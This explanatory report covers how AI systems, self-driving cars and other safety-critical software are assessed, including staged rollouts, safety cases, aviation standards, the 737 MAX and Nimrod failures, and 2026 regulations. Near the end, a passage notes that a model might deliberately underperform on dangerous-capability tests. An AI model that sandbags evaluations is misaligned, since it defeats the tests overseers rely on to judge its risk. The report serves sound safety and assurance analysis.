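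AI reviewers covered most of that company's changes by the end of the study, but how much they help depends on which defects they find. Suppose a person and an AI reviewer each catch 60% of defects. Only 16% of defects get past both if they miss defects independently, but 40% do if the AI finds only the defects that the person would have found anyway. An AI reviewer may also miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code, especially if both are the same model and were given the same ambiguous request. A company can test this by planting different kinds of defects and comparing which ones human and AI reviewers catch.

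A company might require a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change, but the workload could leave too little time for careful review. Developers at the company in the study each merged about 44 changes a month, and about 90% of them were labelled as AI-authored. If each senior engineer approved the work of four colleagues, that would be about eight changes every working day. At half an hour each, reviewing would take four hours a day. An engineer who has only five minutes for each change will probably catch obvious mistakes but miss subtle ones that surface years later. Reserving senior approval for risky changes, such as those to payments or passwords, would leave more time for each.

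### California's permits

California's 2026 rules for self-driving cars define stages by miles driven. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies for the deployment permit it needs to run a commercial service.

The table combines the requirements in California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, which covers testing, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

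| Application | Ordinary cars | Heavy trucks | Operating data required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles | Miles, system failures, crashes, hard braking |
| Driverless deployment | 50,000 miles without a driver | 500,000 miles | Miles, crashes, hard braking, cars that got stuck |
| Major change to a driverless testing permit | 25,000 miles with a safety driver | 250,000 miles | Same as for driverless testing |
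| Major change to a deployment permit | 25,000 miles, with or without a driver | 250,000 miles | Test data to support an updated safety case |

Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles at each step. Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states, if conditions there are comparable. The miles must cover the whole operational design domain, so a company can't drive them all on its easiest streets.

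These distances are far too short to show statistically that a car is safe. Human drivers in the areas studied by IIHS had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or about 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A driverless car that crashed ten times as often would have a 13% chance of completing its 50,000 miles without a crash. After 50,000 miles without a crash, the upper bound on a car's crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate. To show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a company would have to drive them about 5,500 times the required distance without a death.

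The 50,000 miles with a safety driver are even less informative about crashes, because the driver prevents some of them. Those miles are more useful for counting system failures, which happen more often than crashes. If the software fails once every 1,000 miles, the company will have about 50 failures to study before it removes the driver.

The DMV reviews a safety case as well as the mileage, which it doesn't treat as proof of safety. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the DMV can grant a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. A company could meet the mileage requirement and still be refused a permit, or get one even though nobody has measured its cars' crash rate precisely.

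The test mileage for a change can be too short for the same reason. Suppose a company wants to add freeways and its test cars encounter a lane closure once every 500 miles. In 25,000 miles they would encounter 50 closures. Even if they handled all 50 correctly, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 6% of closures, and a large fleet failing at that rate would regularly drive into closed lanes.

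Limiting the size of the first commercial fleet would do more to contain the danger. Suppose a company's cars are ten times as deadly as human drivers, and each covers 50,000 miles a year. A hundred of them would kill someone about every two years, while 10,000 would kill about 55 people a year. If the cars also crash ten times as often as human drivers, the smaller fleet would have about 17 crashes in its first month, compared with about two for human drivers over the same distance. That difference is enough for a regulator to stop the expansion. The new rules let the DMV restrict fleet size, locations, speeds and weather when public safety requires it.

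### Gradual software rollout

Software companies use much shorter stages. They install an update on a small share of machines, often called a canary group, and compare that group's errors with those of machines still running the old version. If the new version does worse, an automatic system restores the old one.

Suppose the old version fails on one request in 1,000, and the canary group handles 100,000 requests. If the update is harmless, the company expects about 100 failures. It might roll back the update automatically if there are more than 130 failures. That threshold would reject about one harmless update in 600. It would catch 95% of updates that raise the failure rate by half, but only about 3% of those that raise it by a tenth. Detecting smaller differences takes more requests, and therefore a larger group or a longer wait.

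Comparing a canary group on the new version with machines on the old one works well for faults that cause trouble immediately. A one-day comparison will miss a memory leak that takes ten days to crash a machine. It will also miss a security flaw, because the new version behaves just like the old one until an attacker finds the flaw.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had disrupted hospitals and airlines and crashed about 8.5 million machines, a Microsoft figure cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

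The CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of machines in 2024 contained instructions for detecting a new kind of attack, not a new version of the company's program. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of the program in stages but did not do so for updates of this kind. The fault crashed machines almost at once, so even a short first stage would have revealed it. Security companies have a reason to keep stages short, since attackers may strike while an update waits. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to one in 1,000 of the affected machines, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

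Past success had given the company false confidence. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to detection instructions that could refer to 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike had tested this type of instruction in March and used it successfully in April, but those instructions accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The July update required a particular value, so the program looked for the missing input, read memory it should not have, and crashed Windows. The months of trouble-free operation were no evidence about the 21st input because no earlier instruction had required the program to read it.

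Withdrawing the update didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. Many kept restarting, and somebody had to fix them by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines to be back online. Rollback also can't recall an email an agent has sent or undo a payment it has made, so the size of the first stage matters more for such actions. CrowdStrike has since added more stages and acceptance checks for these updates, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

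### Bootstrapping

Developers often choose the size of each stage by intuition. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much more a company can operate its system while keeping the risk of an accident below a chosen limit, and they call this amount the confidence horizon. Each period without an accident extends the horizon and allows a limited expansion, which can then produce more evidence.

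Conservative Bayesian Inference starts from an assessor's prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. The confidence horizon is then a fixed multiple, k, of the operation completed so far without an accident.

In one example, a developer is 80% confident that its self-driving cars would cause at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. It wants at least a 90% chance of no accident at each step, which gives a k of 3. After one car has driven for a month, the developer can run three cars for the next month. It then has four car-months of experience, enough to support up to 12 more, and chooses to run nine cars in the third month. By the end of that month it has 13 car-months, enough to support another 39, so the nine cars can continue for 4.3 months before the developer has to recalculate.

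Each step carries up to a 10% risk, but the total risk over these early steps is not much more than 20%, because the developer began with 80% confidence in the cars. The example treats cars that meet the accident target as if they never crashed, which is accurate enough for about 100 car-months of 10,000 kilometres each.

The table gives the prior confidence that Bishop and colleagues require for a 95% chance of no accident in the next step.

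| Size of the next step, compared with all past operation | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as large | 50% |
| The same size | 82% |
| 5 times as large | 92% |
| 100 times as large | 95% |

Past operation can make up for weak prior confidence when the next release stage is small. If that stage is 100 times as large as everything before it, the assessor needs to be about 95% confident before she sees any evidence, so the earlier stages contribute almost nothing.

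A growing fleet also reaches its horizon sooner. If k is 5 and the number of cars stays constant, one year without an accident supports five more years. But if a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time. It reaches six times its first-year total after about 2.45 years (√6), so the first year supports only another 1.45 years.

The method assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same, or that the developer can show that any changes did not make the cars less safe. One test car can't sample all the places where a large fleet will drive. A single accident removes all the confidence the method has built up. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable for the first months of operation, but admit that the method becomes inadequate once a fleet is so large that even acceptably safe cars have accidents.

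Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, argues in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that this approach exposes other road users to undue risk, and that releasing updates in phases does too. He would make expansion depend on the safety case instead of on accumulated testing. His slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that testing for safety without a driver is itself unsafe.

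Koopman is right that the early stages provide little evidence about deaths. Cars 100 times as deadly as human drivers would have a more than 90% chance of completing the 13 car-months in the example without killing anyone. Most of the confidence comes from the 80% the developer started with, and if that figure is unjustified, so is the expansion. But a company that releases its cars without such a calculation takes the same risk, and it may expand much faster. Bishop and colleagues' method at least makes the accepted risk explicit, so a regulator can decide whether to allow it.

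The calculation also assumes that the developer learns of every accident immediately. Suppose a developer applies the same method to a software agent, running one copy in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, but harm takes two months to discover. At the end of the third month, only the first month's work is old enough to count. That work supports three more agent-months, but the developer has already used 12 since. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to run a single copy for four months before adding more.

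## Safety cases and the standards regulators apply

Bishop and colleagues' method starts from a developer's confidence in its cars, such as 80%, which the developer has to justify to others. Developers usually use a mixture of proofs, test results, operating records and expert review, because each covers only part of the system. In a safety case, the developer explains how this evidence fits together.

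### A safety case for a shuttle

A safety case starts with a main claim, for example, that a vehicle is acceptably safe on a certain route. The developer divides this into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims. Reviewers then look for defeaters, reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is genuine.

Suppose a company wants to run five driverless shuttles on a two-mile loop around a hospital, at no more than 15 miles an hour. Its main claim is that the shuttles will injure someone at most once per million miles. The table gives a much shortened safety case for that claim.

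| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle never exceeds 15 miles an hour | Formal proof of the speed limiter | The speed sensor is accurate | The wheels slip on ice and the sensor reads too low |
| It stops for people in its path | Simulation and track tests | The test scenarios resemble the loop | The scenarios include no wheelchairs |
| Its software rarely fails in ordinary driving | Takeovers and system failures over 60,000 miles with an attendant on board | Attendants notice every failure | Attendants take over before a failure becomes visible |
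| The same model seldom injures anyone elsewhere | Injury rate in another city | Traffic and pedestrians are similar | Hospital patients walk more slowly |
| Updates don't make it less safe | One shuttle runs each update for two weeks before the others | Faults appear within two weeks | A memory leak takes a month to cause a crash |
| The company learns of every injury | Incident reports and video | The cameras cover every side | A door traps a hand out of view |

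If the 60,000 miles passed without an injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is 50 per million miles, 50 times the rate in the main claim. The five shuttles might cover 100,000 miles a year, so they would need 30 years to support the claim by driving alone. The remaining support has to come from the evidence in the other rows, and an assessor has to judge whether it is enough.

Even if all six claims are true, the shuttle could still hurt somebody, for example by moving off while a passenger is boarding. To argue that the list of claims is complete, the company also needs a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for ways the shuttle could cause harm.

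A long safety case can also be weak even if each claim in it looks strong, because the doubts add up. If each of the six claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 26% when the claims are independent, and it could be as high as 30% when they are not.

### What three standards accept as proof

DO-178C is the standard that regulators such as the FAA accept for software on aircraft. Developers assign each program a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives. For example, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and have someone other than the author check much of the work.

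They must also show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. Suppose a warning sounds if an airplane is low and is either descending fast or has its landing gear up. At level A, the tests must show that each of these three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes only four well-chosen combinations out of the eight possible. But if the warning should also depend on airspeed and nobody wrote that requirement, full coverage will not reveal the omission. DO-178C does not require a measured failure rate at any level.

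IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. At level 3, a function that works continuously must have less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the software in such a function inherits a reliability requirement, yet the standard recommends development methods instead of requiring anyone to demonstrate that reliability.

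An annex to the standard allows statistical evidence for software that already has an operating history. To support level 3 with 99% confidence, a company needs 46 million hours without a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a client with about 100 million hours, more than twice that, but they would still reject the record unless the client's safety case showed that the conditions for calculating a bound were met.

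The calculation assumes that each run, from start-up to shutdown, is independent of the one before. This condition can fail on Linux, because the kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers, so data from one run can affect the next.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers self-driving cars and other autonomous products. It requires the company to write a safety case, have an independent assessor examine it, and keep checking it after release with safety performance indicators. It doesn't prescribe a number of miles or a set of tests. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, the shuttle company could count how often a shuttle passes within half a metre of a pedestrian. If this happens more often than the safety case allows, the company has to investigate, even if nobody has been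 hurt.

This makes UL 4600 the best suited of the three to software that changes after release, but much depends on the choice of indicators. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, a European Commission presentation from October 2026 reported tests of several indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. Among a million normal stretches, however, about 117,000 would on average look more dangerous than a randomly chosen crash. An indicator like this may help a company notice that its cars are getting worse, but a single alarm is weak evidence of danger.

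### Whether a good process gives reliable software

Supporters of the aviation process point out that investigators have not blamed a fatal airliner crash on code that failed to meet its requirements. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so this record is substantial evidence that the process works. It doesn't show which parts of the process are responsible, or whether the same process would work for a new kind of software made by people with less experience.

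Pilots and backup systems also prevent some software failures from becoming accidents. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth. Australian investigators found that a latent software fault had let a flight computer use data from an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The pilots regained control and landed safely, so the incident does not appear in a count of fatal crashes.

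The experiment that Rushby and colleagues proposed in 2014 could test how well compliance predicts failure-free operation. Without such results, a developer can reasonably cite DO-178C as a reason to expect few faults, but Littlewood's doubt about inferring a rate of one failure in a billion hours from a good process remains.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software that does exactly what its requirements state can still cause a crash. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. It therefore classed a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major", a category of failure that may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the limit would have been once in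 a billion flight hours, and the rules would not have allowed a single failure to cause it.

MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 the sensor it was using gave false readings on a Lion Air flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the airplane crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The classification depended heavily on the assumption about pilots. Suppose MCAS activated by mistake once in 100,000 hours, as the "major" category allows, and pilots failed to recover one time in ten. That would cause one crash every million hours, 1,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. To stay within that limit, pilots could fail to recover at most once in 10,000 activations.

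The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor fault, which also set off a stall warning and several other alerts. A House committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing therefore had evidence against its assumption years before the first crash.

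The Lion Air airplane had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew regained control but left the most important symptoms out of their report. After the crash, the FAA reminded pilots to switch off the electric motor that moves the tail surface. The Ethiopian crew did so but could not move the surface by hand at the speed they were flying. An indicator tied to the assumption, such as how long pilots take to recover, might have exposed the problem sooner if crews had reported every case.

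### Confirmation bias and how to counter it

Nancy Leveson, who worked with John Knight on the experiment on separately written programs, criticized safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wrote that if engineers are asked to argue that a system is safe, they will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommended that they look for ways it could cause harm instead.

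A British military accident supports her concern. In 2006 a Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft's recently completed safety case should have identified the danger of leaking fuel reaching a very hot pipe. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems, which prepared it, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The customer and the independent adviser accepted the work anyway.

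Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written with the people who operate the equipment. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage authors from assuming that the equipment is safe.

Defenders of safety cases also recommend having independent reviewers challenge them. The flawed Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, so independence in name is not enough. A reviewer needs access to the evidence, enough time to examine it, and the power to withhold approval without losing the next contract.

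Another reply is to make the search for defeaters part of the method. In Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have safety-case writers record the doubts about each claim and explain how they resolved them. For the 737 MAX, one doubt would have been that pilots might react slowly with several alarms sounding, and Boeing could have tested this in a simulator within days. The writers still have to think of the doubt and be willing to record it. A regulator could check how well reviewers find problems by planting flaws in a copy of a safety case, just as Utah could plant errors among its AI prescriptions.

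Leveson's objection is a good reason to distrust a safety case that only its authors have examined. It is a weaker reason to prefer a checklist, since a certification process built largely on prescribed requirements failed to catch Boeing's mistaken assumption. Nobody has compared the accident records of similar systems approved by each method, so the evidence on both sides comes mostly from individual failures.

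### Vehicle law in late 2026

In California, companies must now describe a safety case when they apply to test autonomous vehicles without a driver or to run a commercial service. The definition of a safety case in the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 14 topics, from remote assistance to misuse by passengers, and calls for performance indicators like those in UL 4600. The evidence must address hardware and software malfunctions, hazards that arise without a malfunction, AI, cybersecurity and daily operations.

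Companies submit a description of this evidence rather than all of it, because the full set may be "highly technical and voluminous". The California DMV does not specify one standard for companies to follow, because it recognizes none that covers everything. It may consult outside experts but does not have to, so independent challenge is not guaranteed.

The DMV also dropped a proposal that companies report important changes to their safety case within ten business days. Companies had objected that it was unclear which changes would count. The DMV now receives a new description only with an application or when it asks for one. A company that updates its software monthly could therefore release 12 versions in a year without submitting a new description, unless it applies to change its permit or the DMV asks.

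In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted identical requirements for self-driving systems under two treaties, one from 1958 and one from 1998. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 treaty voted, all in favor. Under that treaty, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition. Each member of the 1998 treaty decides whether to put the rules into national law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

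The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The parties have six months from July 30, 2026, to object, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, object.

Manufacturers will have to show that their system drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful" human. They will need a safety case, an audited safety management system, and monitoring after release. UN News (2026) reports that simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

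Authorities will therefore have to exercise a lot of judgement, and the regulation's guidance is uneven. A British paper from September, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements with no instructions for assessing them, and assessment instructions with no matching requirement. Japan has also raised the concern that when one AI model does all the driving, investigators may be unable to find out why it made a mistake, which makes it hard to argue that an update has corrected the problem.

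Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 set a similar standard. Lewis Silkin's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that authorized vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that their use must make British roads safer overall. The government published draft principles in June 2026, and its consultation closed on September 9. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), the full system should follow by late 2027, with a yearly evaluation of each fleet's performance.

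This standard is stricter than Waymo's benchmark, the average driver. Suppose drunk, tired and distracted drivers drive a tenth of all miles but have half of all serious crashes. Everyone else's crash rate would then be 56% of the average, so a car 30% safer than average, with a rate of 70%, would not be good enough. The draft principles have no real figures for a benchmark, so they describe how a careful driver behaves, for example in anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions.

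U.S. federal law still has no safety standard for how a self-driving car must drive. NHTSA proposed a voluntary program, AV STEP, in which independent assessors would have examined companies' systems, but withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026, because it expected few companies to join. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers objected to the reporting burden, while the National Safety Council wanted the program to be mandatory.

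NHTSA plans to identify skills that self-driving cars must have and write tests for them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview that manufacturers should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, Claims Journal, 2026). He hopes to finish before the presidential term ends in January 2029. Fixed tests are easier to enforce than a safety case because two inspectors should reach the same result. However, manufacturers can tune their software to pass them, and a car can pass every test and still fail in a situation the tests don't cover.

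The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and will take comments until July 2027. It has also proposed removing rules that assume a human driver. One proposal would let driverless cars omit the brake pedal, and another, described in Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*, would let them omit manual turn signals.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would require manufacturers to write a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Center for Auto Safety objected that manufacturers would not have to submit it routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February, and The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will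 lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

### Audits of AI companies

Some AI developers and governments have adopted safety cases for general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute has published templates, and Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for reviewing a safety case before releasing a model with certain dangerous capabilities. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments a developer might make, including that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards would prevent one, or that it would behave well even without them.

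Inability is the easiest of these arguments to test, because experts can try to get the model to do the dangerous task. But the model might underperform on purpose, which would undermine the test. The argument also stops working once a model can do the task, and the developer then has to show that its safeguards work against attacks nobody has tried yet.

In the United States, six companies have agreed to outside audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring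 auditors.

An audit of internal controls can confirm that a company runs the tests it says it runs, keeps complete records and reports incidents. Like compliance with DO-178C, this is evidence about a process and doesn't show how often a model does harm. An auditor could measure the rate of harm more directly by checking a random sample of transcripts from real use. As with the Nimrod's adviser, the result would be much weaker evidence if the company could choose which transcripts she saw or replace her after an unfavorable report.
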